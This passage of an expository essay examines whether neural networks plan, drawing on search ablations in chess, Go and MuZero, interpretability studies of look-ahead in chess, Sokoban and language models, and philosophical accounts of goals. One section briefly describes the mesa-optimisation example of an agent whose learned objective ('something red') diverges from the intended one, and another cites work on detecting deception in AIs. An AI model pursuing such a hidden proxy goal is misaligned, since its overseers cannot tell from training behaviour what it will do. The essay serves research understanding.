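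The program that earned the rating against people sometimes used Stockfish, an engine that searches, but only to finish games that it was already winning. In a winning position, several moves can all have ratings close to 100 per cent, and the program, which has no record of its earlier moves, may switch between winning plans without finishing the game. In one game, it had a forced checkmate in three moves and chose a checkmate in five. The researchers therefore had Stockfish choose among the five best moves whenever all five had ratings above 99 per cent.

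Against other programs on Lichess, the rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues think this may be because people resign lost games and programs don't, because the two groups' ratings aren't comparable, or because programs punish tactical mistakes more severely. They also concede that the networks of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, play better without search than theirs does.

Their title calls this planning, yet they also write that their policy "cannot explicitly plan ahead". The two are consistent if the title refers to where the ratings came from and the remark to what the program does during a game. In the strict sense, the program doesn't plan, since extra time wouldn't change its ratings. The results only suggest that it plans in the looser sense. With the total number of parameters held fixed, accuracy on puzzles was about 55 per cent with two layers, 41 per cent with four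 and 81 per cent with sixteen, and then levelled off. The overall rise is what one would expect if the layers carried out successive steps of a calculation, but deeper networks are often better at tasks that involve no look-ahead too.

### Taking the search away

A more direct test is to have the same network play with and without search. The chess ratings below come from a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, and the Go ratings from a separate one by Silver and colleagues, so the ratings can't be compared across the two games.

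| Program | Most probable move | Best predicted result | With tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3055 | – | 5185 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network (chess) | – | 2299 | – |

A lead of 200 Elo points corresponds to winning three games in four. Taken literally, AlphaGo Zero's 2130-point lead over its own network means that the network would win fewer than one game in 100,000. Yet the network was only 89 points behind the version of AlphaGo that defeated the European champion in 2015. In an online argument about these programs, one side held that the network accounts for almost all of the program's strength and that search corrects its occasional oversights. The other side held that the network is weak without search. The network's rating can support either view, depending on whether one compares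 the network with people or with the complete program.

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) examines which uses of search matter most in MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of how the game works. MuZero uses search to calculate what the network should learn, to choose actions during training, and to choose actions afterwards. The researchers switched these uses on and off in eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and Go on a 9×9 board. They scored performance on a scale where 0 is an untrained network and 100 is the full program.

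| Where the program uses tree search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (only one step of look-ahead, for learning) | 46.7 |
| Only to choose actions in training | 66.7 |
| Only to calculate what to learn | 68.5 |
| For both purposes in training, but not afterwards | 90.3 |
| In training and afterwards | 100 |

A network trained with search therefore keeps most of the benefit when it runs without search. Searching after training helped a lot only in Go and Acrobot, a task in which a program has to swing a jointed pendulum upright. The search during training didn't have to be deep, since looking just two steps ahead gave reasonable results even in Go and Sokoban.

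More search could also worsen performance. When Hamrick and colleagues increased the number of simulations to 625 after training, the median score fell 4.7 points below that of the normal program. Breadth-first search, which tries every action instead of concentrating on those to which the network gives high probability, made performance collapse even with a perfect simulator of the environment. In Sokoban, comparing the five available actions by their estimated values was much worse than following the network. The likely cause is the optimiser's curse, since the value estimates are least accurate for actions that the network rarely takes. More thinking can therefore be expected to improve a decision only when a good enough evaluation guides it.

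Hamrick and colleagues tested whether search helps in unfamiliar situations. They trained programs on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of a simplified Pac-Man, then tested them on mazes of a different kind. Search with the learned model helped very slightly, and search with a perfect simulator helped somewhat more, but neither came close to the performance of programs trained on the new mazes. The search still depended on a network that had learned its move preferences and value estimates from the original mazes.

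### Generative planners with and without search

In classical planning problems, where a program can check any plan exactly, recent work has tested search on top of models that generate plans. In *Efficient Test-time Inference for Generative Planning Models with OCL Search*, Gieselmann, Samson and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer for each of four kinds of problem. Each transformer learned from 100,000 problems with imperfect solutions. It is a goal-conditioned model that predicts the next action from the starting state, the goal and the actions so far.

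They then gave several procedures ten minutes per problem with the same model. Best-of-n sampled complete plans and kept the shortest one that worked. Monte Carlo tree search used the model to complete partial plans. Their own method, OCLGen, records the states it has reached, grouped by how many steps each took. It picks a promising state, uses the model to continue from there for a while, and tries alternatives at the points where the model's predictions were uncertain. For problems whose shortest solution was known, the table shows how many plans were that short.

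| Problem | Best-of-n | Monte Carlo tree search | OCLGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (630 problems) | 85 | 180 | 528 |
| Logistics (169) | 59 | 64 | 104 |
| Labyrinth (1,000) | 444 | 605 | 988 |
| Sokoban (489) | 251 | 291 | 377 |

Best-of-n found a working plan for at least 98.8 per cent of the full set of test problems in every category. Repeated sampling was therefore enough to reach the goal, and the more organised searches mainly helped to reach it in fewer steps. Best-of-n is itself a simple form of search because it selects among candidates, so the comparison does not test planning without search.

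Gieselmann and colleagues also retrained the model on the plans that OCLGen found and, as in AlphaGo Zero, the model learned much of what the search had found. In Blocksworld, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks, the best of ten samples averaged 69.5 steps before retraining and 41.4 after three rounds. That is shorter than the 43.9 steps that the original model averaged with ten minutes of OCLGen per problem. The share of problems solved fell slightly, from 99.9 to 99.3 per cent.

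Adding search doesn't always help. In *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026) trained a network to estimate how many steps to the goal would remain after each action. They used these estimates in a greedy policy, which takes the action with the best estimate at each step and never goes back. They also used them to guide a version of A*, a standard search algorithm that can return to earlier states.

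| Test | Greedy policy | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, very large problems | 100% | 79% |
| Spanner, very large problems | 100% | 27% |
| Sokoban, larger than in training | 14% | 32% |
| Sokoban, same size as in training | 68% | 100% |
| The Witness, a puzzle with many dead ends | 67% | 100% |
| PushWorld, a relative of Sokoban | 47% | 100% |

The Blocksworld result is remarkable because the network trained only on problems with fewer than 30 blocks, and the largest test had 488. Aichmüller and colleagues give two reasons why search did worse there. Large problems have so many possible actions that the search reached its limit of 10,000 steps or one hour. The network was also better at ranking the actions available in one state than at comparing states far apart in the search tree, which A* has to do. Returning to earlier states helped far more in puzzles where a wrong move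 can make the goal unreachable. The greedy policy still depended on search, because the network learned from the searches it guided during training.

Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2025), in *Planning as Descent*, make plans by improving random trajectories instead of sampling from a learned distribution of plans. Their network scores a whole future trajectory on how plausible it is and whether it reaches the goal. To make a plan, a program starts with 768 random trajectories, adjusts each one twice in the direction that improves its score, and picks from the five best, preferring faster ones. On a task where a robot arm moves a cube, this succeeded 95 per cent of the time after training on narrow expert demonstrations, compared with 68 per cent for the best earlier method and 6 per cent for copying the demonstrators' actions for each goal.

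With more varied and much noisier training data, Vélez García and colleagues reached 98 per cent, while the best earlier method reached 99. That earlier method learns the values of actions in training and doesn't refine trajectories when it acts. The systems differ in what they learn as well as in how they choose, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the contribution of search. The results do show that the advantage of search can disappear when the training data cover more situations.

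### Why no sampler can be fast and exact on every problem

Computational complexity limits how far training can replace search. Suppose a robot faces a row of n switches and a panel of lamps. It can set each switch once, either up or down, and each setting lights certain lamps, which then stay lit. The goal is to light every lamp in n steps. A proposed plan is easy to check by following its n actions and looking at the panel, but finding a plan may be very hard because there are 2ⁿ ways to set the switches, or about 10³⁰ for 100 switches.

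This problem is a form of the satisfiability problem. Each switch stands for a statement that may be true or false, and each lamp stands for a requirement such as "A is true or B is false". A plan exists exactly when some choice of true and false meets every requirement. Satisfiability is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check once found, and a fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. "Fast" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Planning with a limit on the number of steps is therefore also NP-complete, provided that the limit isn't enormous compared with the description of the problem.

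Suppose a fast sampler could draw exactly from p(plan | success) for every such problem, starting from a flat prior. Drawing one plan and checking it would then show whether a problem has a solution, because the sampler would always return a successful plan if one existed. The sampler would therefore solve every problem in NP quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

The difficulty remains if the sampler is slightly inexact. If a fast sampler succeeded on every solvable problem with a probability of at least one half, 20 draws would miss a solution less than once in a million times, and a fast sampler that reliable is nearly as hard to believe in as an exact one. So a fast sampler must fail almost every time on some solvable problems. Most complexity theorists also expect that a network whose size grows only moderately with the number of switches can't solve every problem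 of each size, however long it is trained.

A learned sampler therefore has to be approximate, specialised or slow. Rejection sampling is exact but slow. With 100 switches and a single solution, it would need about 10³⁰ draws. In Blocksworld, a specialised rule always works: put every block on the table, then build the required stacks from the bottom up. It needs at most two moves per block, though the plan may be longer than necessary. Gieselmann and colleagues note that finding the shortest plan in Blocksworld is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP, and that Sokoban is complete for PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is probably larger. Aichmüller and colleagues conclude from Sokoban's complexity that it has no perfect general policy.

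This fits their results, in which the greedy policy solved every Blocksworld problem but did much worse than search on Sokoban. But the theory concerns the worst cases as problems grow, and many real problems are far from those, so it can't predict how a network will do on a particular set of puzzles.

The argument also applies to search, since no search algorithm can be fast and exact on every problem. But search can take a second on an easy problem and a week on a hard one, while a single pass takes the same time for any two problems of the same size. So a planner that never fails on solvable problems needs a way to keep working on the hard ones. This supports something like Garfinkel's strict sense as a requirement on general and reliable planners, but it doesn't show that the extra work must consist of generating and comparing candidates, or that a system that solves only some problems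 isn't planning when it solves them.

### Whether everything is search

Another reply to the original argument is that a single pass does search, because everything does. For any function f, one can define a score S(x, y) that is 1 if y = f(x) and 0 otherwise. Then

$$f(x) = \arg\max_y S(x, y),$$

so whatever computes f picks the highest-scoring option. By this reasoning, a pocket calculator that works out 7 × 8 searches through all the numbers and finds that 56 has the top score.

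The equation is correct, but it only describes the calculator's answer. The calculator doesn't compute a score for 55 or 57. Nor would the scores help, because one must already know that 7 × 8 is 56 to tell which number should score 1. Search is useful when one can evaluate a candidate without already knowing the answer. For example, the robot can test whether *open, fetch, walk* gets it through the door before it has found a sequence that works.

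We can also tell the two apart by interfering with them. If a programmer raises AlphaGo's evaluation of the positions that follow a rejected move, and changes nothing else, the search will start to favour that move. The calculator has no stored evaluation of 57 to raise. The Go network without its search is an intermediate case. It has a number for each move, and raising one can change its choice, but the number might be based on how the board looks rather than on the moves that follow.

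The same objection applies to the claim that planning is sampling, as the example of sorting a list by random shuffles showed. A program can be described as searching or as sampling regardless of what happens inside it, so neither description can show that a network searches or that a search algorithm samples.

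## Evidence of look-ahead inside networks that output one step at a time

To find out whether a network looks ahead, researchers study its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output.

Suppose a network controls the robot at the locked door and has just chosen to fetch the key. It may only have stored information that will help with the next action but had no effect on this one, such as the fact that the door is locked. It may have looked ahead along one sequence of actions, choosing to fetch the key because it represented opening the door afterwards. Or it may have compared several sequences, such as going through the door and climbing through a window, and fetched the key because it rated the door higher. Only the comparison is search, but looking ahead along one sequence already uses a represented future to choose a present action.

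### Probes, interventions and extra time

A probe is a small program that researchers train to predict something from a network's activations. If a probe can predict "open" while the robot is still fetching the key, the activations contain information about the later action. But the activations may only record where the key and the door are, and the probe may compute the plan from that. Researchers check for this by training the same kind of probe on the raw input or on a network with random weights. Even if a probe passes this check, it doesn't show that the network uses the information.

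Researchers test whether a network uses a representation by changing some of its activations and seeing whether the output changes. They can set activations to zero (ablation), add a pattern that represents something, such as "go left" (steering), or copy in activations from a run on a different input (patching). If erasing the representation of "open" stops the robot from fetching the key, the represented future action was influencing the present one. But a large change can also disrupt a network for unrelated reasons, so researchers compare it with random changes of the same size. They also can't tell from an intervention on one line of play whether the network considered others.

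One behavioural test is to give a network extra thinking time. It suits recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves and can keep computing while the game is paused. If such a network solves more problems after a pause, its later computation builds on its earlier computation, as the strict sense of planning requires. The improvement alone doesn't show what the network was computing.

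### A chess network and the move after next

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network of Leela Chess Zero without its tree search. The network has 15 layers and keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so one can test what each square contributes. They kept about 22,500 puzzles, out of 900,000, that this network solved and a weaker version didn't. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third, counting both players' moves.

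For each puzzle, they altered the board slightly, in a way that changed the network's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker version. They then patched activations from the altered board into a run on the original, one square at a time. Patching the third move's destination in layer 10 reduced the odds of the correct first move by as much, on average, as a fall in probability from 50 to 13 per cent. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50 to 37 per cent. If the network sacrificed the knight only because the position around g6 looked promising, the third move's destination, h4, should have mattered little.

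They also found a component that often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. A single number controls this transfer, out of about 1.5 million of its kind. Setting it to zero had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50 to 18 per cent in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other components follow the way a particular piece moves. When the solution ran beyond three moves, blocking the components that trace where the piece making the third move could go next had an effect that large in 60 per cent of puzzles. A probe read the third move's destination with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent on a network with random weights.

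These results are good evidence of look-ahead along one line of play. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compares lines. They also chose puzzles that were likely to need look-ahead, so the results don't show how often it occurs in ordinary play.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. The seventh move was hard to decode from the network, though still easier than from a random network. Cruz also selected 609 puzzles in which the network gave each of two good first moves a probability of about one half. Patching the third move's destination in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. This suggests that the network follows both lines and that each later move counts in favour of the first move of its line. It doesn't show that the network compares the lines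 in a separate step, because probabilities add up to 1, so anything that weakens one option strengthens the other. Cruz found that the backward-carrying component responds to particular patterns of squares, wherever in the line they occur, and conceded that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

A network can also find the right move through look-ahead but not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, calculated which move the Leela network would output if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the correct move first but the final output didn't. They repeated the earlier tests on these puzzles and found similar evidence of look-ahead. A probe decoded the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. Most of the missed solutions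 involved a sacrifice, but the network usually played a quiet move. When they steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of them.

The tree search that supplies the network's training targets would have given the correct move 93 per cent of the weight in these positions, so the training objective didn't cause the wrong moves. Sandmann and colleagues think the network learned to prefer safe play, which is sensible in most games, and that this preference overrode the look-ahead here. A wrong move is therefore weak evidence that a network didn't look ahead, and finding look-ahead inside a network isn't enough to predict its move.

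### A network that paces before pushing a box

Sokoban players push boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network to play the game by trial and error, with no simulator or search algorithm. The network runs its three layers three times for each move and carries its activations over to the next move. After a billion training steps, it solved 99 per cent of new levels.

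Guez and colleagues proposed judging whether a network plans by its behaviour, and suggested three signs: generalising to new situations, learning from little data and making good use of extra time. To test the third, they made their network stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. It then solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels, while a simpler recurrent network didn't improve.

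Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a similar network, which gained 4.7 per cent from six extra steps. It sometimes walked in a circle before touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. When they replaced a circle with an equally long pause, the network made exactly the same moves as it had after the circle for at least 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of levels. The circles therefore seem to give the network time to compute. In the levels that it solved only with a pause, it put its first box on a target about four steps earlier, on average, when it had no pause, so the extra time made it less greedy.

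A sceptic can accept all this and still deny that the network considers any future. Its layers mostly pass information between neighbouring squares, so a pause might just give information about a distant wall time to reach the box. The extra computation would then only refine the network's description of the present board. Taufeeque and colleagues gave one weak argument against this. A network without memory did worse, even though information travels further across the board in each of its passes. They said they couldn't rule out heuristics that take several steps to compute.

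They also trained probes for several features of the future and then intervened to change each probe's reading. The reading scores below are out of 100 and penalise both misses and false alarms. The best-case column counts an intervention as a success if any of the alternatives they tried changed the network's behaviour as intended, because the network often did not follow interventions that would have led it to trap a box.

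| What the probe reads | Reading score | Interventions that worked, on average | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86 | 44% | 78% |
| Next box to move | 74 | 6% | 15% |
| Direction in which the player will move | 72 | 7% | 21% |
| Next target to fill | 54 | 5% | 13% |

The probes could read the player's future direction and the next box fairly well from the network's representations, but changing those representations rarely changed what the network did. Only the representations of the boxes' directions strongly influenced its behavior. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that the network has a plan that causes its actions, but they found very little evidence of search. They couldn't find two plans present at the same time, or any values that might decide between them.

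### Paths that grow and compete

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) require a planning system to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them guide its actions. For every square, their probes predicted which way the player would next step onto it and which way a box would next leave it. Drawn as arrows on the board, these predictions usually formed connected routes.

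Bush and colleagues made the network wait for five steps in 1,000 levels and found that the arrows predicted its later moves steadily better. In the examples they inspected, routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time. Sometimes a short route appeared first and a longer one replaced it when the short one was blocked. This looks like evaluation, but the evidence comes from selected examples.

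To test whether these patterns guide the network's moves, the researchers built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which a box could. They added the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the direction needed at the start of the long one. Doing this in the last layer sent the player the long way in 98.8 per cent of cases and the box in 80.6 per cent, compared with 27.8 and 4.1 per cent for patterns from random probes. The patterns therefore steer the network. But because the researchers blocked the short route themselves at every step, the test doesn't show how the network rejects a route on its own.

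Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) described much of the missing mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The network's memory consists of 96 grids, called channels, with one number for each square of the board. In 59 of them, which the paper calls path channels, a high number on a square means that a box or the player will leave that square in a particular direction. Erasing what these channels had carried over from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, while doing it to a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent.

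The network starts a path by raising the numbers next to boxes and targets. Fixed connections between the channels then extend each path one square at a time, forward from the box and backward from the target. A path turns mainly when it can't continue straight. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers that travel back along a path and erase it, which leaves room for an alternative. If two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one wins.

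A level with two equally good routes directly tested the last step. Both routes appeared at first, with nearly equal activations, and within a few steps one had shut off the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. The 2024 experiments had looked for this comparison between routes without finding it. The network generates candidate routes, removes those that run into obstacles and selects the strongest of the rest, so it searches, even though nobody gave it a search algorithm.

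As the sceptic said, extra time refines numbers attached to squares of the present board. But those numbers represent future pushes, and an obstacle far along a route can change the first push. Value iteration, a standard planning method, refines a table of numbers in much the same way.

However, the evaluation is crude because the numbers don't fall as a route gets longer. The network generally picks shorter routes because they join up sooner. The researchers also couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 channels. They analysed one network in detail and found the same main parts in four others, but all five were small networks trained on a single puzzle.

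### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Language models are much larger, and nobody has described their planning in similar detail. The best-known evidence comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They separated its activations into features, which are patterns that tend to represent something recognisable, such as a word. In their example, the first line of a couplet is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model's second line ends with "a starving rabbit".

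Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break of a rhyming couplet, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" there led to a different ending, while the same change at other positions had no effect. So the model represented two candidates for the last word in advance and used them, rather than improvising the line and looking for a rhyme only at the end. The experiment doesn't show that the model worked out a whole line for each candidate and compared the results.

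It also matters whether the chosen word affects the words before it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) counts an early representation as planning only if it influences all the tokens leading up to the planned word. *What's the plan?* (2026) likewise requires both forward planning, in which the model represents the goal word early, and backward planning, in which it chooses intermediate words that make the goal word more likely. The paper reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In a simple case from *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*, a feature for "accountant" makes a model write "an" instead of "a" beforehand. The same study found that models writing couplets often identify a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead.

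*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) measured how changing a model's rhyme features affects the words before the rhyme. The researchers counted how many tokens the new line shared with the original before the two diverged, and did the same for lines that differed only through random sampling. In models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, changing the rhyme made no more difference than sampling did. In models with 8 and 14 billion, it made a larger difference than sampling, even when the program always took the most likely token.

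Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show that a probe alone can mislead. They studied rhyming couplets, such as one whose lines end in "fright" and "night", in three families of open models. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme word well. In ordinary text, similar probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, so the models did seem to prepare something specific to couplets.

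Ma and Rui then patched in activations from a run with a different rhyme. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break switched the ending to the other rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it had almost no effect, although patching "fright", the first line's last word, worked well. Those two models had information about the rhyme at the line break but apparently went back to "fright" when they needed it. A probe could mistake such stored information for a plan. The size of the Gemma effect is uncertain because the test used five pairs of prompts and the rate varied widely between them. The result also concerns only the ending, so it doesn't show whether the earlier words led up to the rhyme.

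### False first steps

Blondel and colleagues showed that a perfectly trained next-token model takes whole continuations into account, yet most experiments on real models find information about only the next few tokens. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) propose an explanation in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*. Human text differs slightly from model text, so a human prompt leaves the model unsure which continuation fits. At first the model relies on its prior, which may favor the wrong continuation. As it generates more text, its uncertainty shrinks and its plan stabilizes. An early plan would then predict later tokens badly because it changes, even if the model can plan further ahead.

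In their first experiment, Yan and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B each write 69 sequences of 60 guesses at the heights of random British adults, then used regression to predict later guesses from the models' activations. Predictions were much worse for guesses further ahead. But for guesses eight tokens ahead, the share of variation that the regression explained rose as the sequences went on, to nearly 80 per cent for Llama and almost 100 per cent for Qwen.

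The rise fits their account, but it has other possible explanations. They set the temperature to zero, so the text so far determined every later number. If the sequences became more regular or repetitive, activations that only recorded the earlier numbers would also predict the later ones better. Each regression also had thousands of activations to choose from but only 69 data points, and the reported figure measures its fit to those points, not its accuracy on new sequences. The researchers didn't intervene on the activations, so the experiment can't show that the models used a plan.

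The second experiment measured false first steps directly. Each model received 64 random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution and had to continue the series. It then repeated the task with 64 numbers it had generated as the examples. The experiment used seven distributions, with averages from −50 to 50, and ran each 100 times. When the true average was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9 after the real samples and 9.4 after its own.

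The full results are less consistent. Llama's first number moved significantly closer to the true average in three of the seven cases and significantly further from it in two. None of Qwen's seven changes was statistically significant. The experiments therefore support the idea that models can start badly and recover, but give only mixed support to the claim that human-written text is the cause. Yan and colleagues also note that ordinary prose may behave differently from lists of numbers.

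### What sampling leaves open

Saying that a language model "only samples" describes how it chooses its output. A system that samples may still be searching, since a program could run a whole tree search, turn the results into probabilities and draw its move at random from them.

Claim (c) needs more than that, because it holds that sampling from the right distribution is enough for a system to plan. Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B can both finish a couplet with a rhyme, but only Gemma moves the rhyme to the line break and uses it there. Someone who thinks planning depends on the computation could call one system a planner and not another, even if both had the same probability distribution over continuations.

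A defender of (c) can answer that this difference is unimportant if both systems give equally good plans for every starting state and goal. But a network needs some way to produce those probabilities, including for situations that were never in its training data. Bush and colleagues tested their Sokoban network on levels with extra boxes and levels where walls appeared or vanished during play, and its internal routes changed to fit. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the strength of the connections that extend paths by 1.4, and a network trained only on 10 × 10 boards solved a 40 × 40 level. A procedure for extending paths can continue across a board that large, which a list of memorised solutions would not cover.

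## Whether planning requires an explicit goal

A Sokoban level shows where the boxes have to go, so the networks in those experiments received their goal along with the board. A language model receives its goal in a prompt. Some people think this isn't enough, because a planner must have a goal of its own, and a system that samples from p(plan | goal) has only borrowed one. The word "goal" can mean at least four things here:

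- a condition supplied as input, such as the destination a driver types into a navigation system
- a target represented inside the system, which it uses to choose its actions
- a standing aim, which persists from one situation to the next
- a goal that an observer ascribes to the system in order to explain or predict what it does

### Two robots going north

Two robots in the Arctic each drive a mile north every day. The pole-seeker is trying to reach the North Pole. It stores the pole's position and each morning picks the move that leaves the shortest passable route there. The compass robot has an instrument that shows true north, and its only rule is to drive a mile in that direction.

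| Situation | Pole-seeker | Compass robot |
|---|---|---|
| Open ice | Drives a mile north | Drives a mile north |
| Someone moves it 50 miles east overnight | Drives a mile north | Drives a mile north |
| A wide inlet blocks the way | Goes round, heading south for a while if necessary | Stops at the edge |
| Someone wants it to go to a weather station in the west | Turns west once it has the new position | Has nowhere to store a destination |
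| It arrives at the pole | Stops | Has no direction to follow, since every way is south |

Both robots may have a goal in the sense of a condition supplied as input. An operator could have told one to reach the pole and the other to end each day a mile further north. An engineer inspecting them would find the pole's position only in the first robot, and could redirect that robot by changing the position.

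The pole-seeker has a standing aim if its target position stays in memory from day to day. If an operator types in the position every morning, the robot takes the same route but has no aim that lasts beyond that day.

On open ice, an observer can predict both robots correctly by ascribing to each the aim of reaching the pole. At the inlet, this prediction fails for the compass robot. Moving the robots east doesn't distinguish them, because a simple rule that works from any position also produces the purposeful-looking return to course after a disturbance.

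### The case for a represented goal

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". The paper counts planning algorithms as optimisers. Whether a system qualifies depends on its internal structure, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did the optimising. The compass robot is like the cap. Its designer may have wanted it to reach the pole, but the robot does not search internally for a way to get there.

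Hubinger and colleagues use a maze example to show why the internal target matters. An agent gets a reward for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. An agent whose target is "a door" and one whose target is "something red" behave identically in training, so an observer who has seen only the training mazes can't tell which target an agent has. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the first agent goes to a door and the second goes to a red object. Hubinger and colleagues therefore distinguish the objective that a system uses in its search from its "behavioural objective", the one that its behaviour appears to optimise.

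This is a good reason to look for represented goals, but it doesn't establish that planning requires a represented goal. Hubinger and colleagues define optimisation, and saying that planning algorithms optimise doesn't rule out other kinds of planner. They also concede that it is unclear whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives. "Explicitly represented" is also hard to apply to trained networks. In the Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues analysed, the target squares help determine the moves, but the researchers found no score for complete routes, so the network could be described as having an explicit objective or as lacking one.

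The philosopher Michael Bratman emphasizes commitment instead. Bratman (1987) treats intentions as parts of plans that are usually incomplete and guide further reasoning. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned this theory into a design for an artificial agent. It distinguishes the plans an agent has adopted from "plans-as-recipes", its beliefs about what actions would achieve what. Someone who knows three ways to get to the airport has three recipes, but may have no plan to go there. A sample from p(plan | goal) is a recipe in this sense.

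Adopting a plan changes what the agent does next. A woman who has decided to attend a meeting no longer asks herself whether to go. She works out how to get there, ignores options that would make her late, and assumes in her other plans that she will be there. She can also decide to buy a book before deciding how to pay for it. If she plans to spend all her cash at lunch, she can't pay for the book in cash, but she can still buy it another way.

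The agent needs these commitments because thinking takes time, and the world may change meanwhile. Plans must therefore be stable enough to limit what the agent considers but still open to revision, so the design includes a mechanism that reopens a decision when a problem or opportunity is important enough. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, likewise specify an agent's commitment to a goal by stating the conditions under which it may drop the goal.

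Without such commitments, the chess program of Ruoss and colleagues sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing the game. A robot that samples each day's move from its current position could have the same problem at the inlet. If the eastern and western routes are equally long, travelling a mile east makes the eastern route only two miles shorter than the western one. Unless the robot has a tight deadline or a strong preference for short routes, it may well turn back the next morning.

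A language model that has written "go round by the east" has some protection against this, because the sentence stays in its context and makes later steps eastward more likely. The sentence narrows the options and leaves details to fill in, which are two of the jobs Bratman gives to an adopted plan, and it does both even though the model sampled it. Bratman's account is therefore compatible with building a planner out of samples, though it counts against calling a single sample a plan in the full sense.

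The account also does not make commitment necessary for every planner. Bratman and colleagues accept that an idealised agent with unlimited resources might work out the best action afresh at every moment. The pole-seeker does this each morning, and it can because its problem is small.

### Goals that observers ascribe

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) describes the "intentional stance", a method for predicting what something will do. One treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in detail really has beliefs and desires.

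One objection is that this method can attribute goals to anything. A lectern, for example, stays where it is, as it should if it wanted above all to remain at the centre of the civilised world. Dennett answers that this description doesn't help us predict anything, because we already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose its desires to fit. On open ice, "it wants to reach the pole" doesn't help either, since "it drives a mile north" works just as well. But at the inlet, the goal lets us correctly predict that the pole-seeker will detour south, which nobody could have worked out from its previous moves. Dennett can therefore distinguish the two robots without opening them up, as long as the evidence includes what they would do in other circumstances.

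Dennett also denies that ascribed goals exist only in the observer's mind. Martians who could predict every particle in a stockbroker's body would still miss something real if they didn't see that many different movements of the fingers and vocal cords all amount to ordering the same shares. In his account, we try to interpret some of an object's internal states as representations only after we can predict its behaviour by ascribing goals to it. Those states count as representations because of their role in regulating the object's behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues instead begin with the internal objective and expect coherent behaviour to follow.

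The philosopher Jonathan Bennett sets a stricter condition in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*. He points out that a single mechanism, a switch that closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70, explains everything a thermostat does to keep a room near 68 degrees. This explanation doesn't involve a goal of 68 degrees, so describing the thermostat as pursuing one adds nothing. The compass robot fails this test for the same reason. The pole-seeker does better, because its turns to the north, south and west have little in common except where they lead. A critic could still call its route-finding program a single mechanism, but it would be difficult to describe that program without mentioning a destination.

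Language models are harder to judge by this method than people or thermostats. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that we are much less certain what drives, if any, to ascribe to them. Several sets of beliefs and goals may predict a system's behaviour equally well, and there may be no fact about which set it really has.

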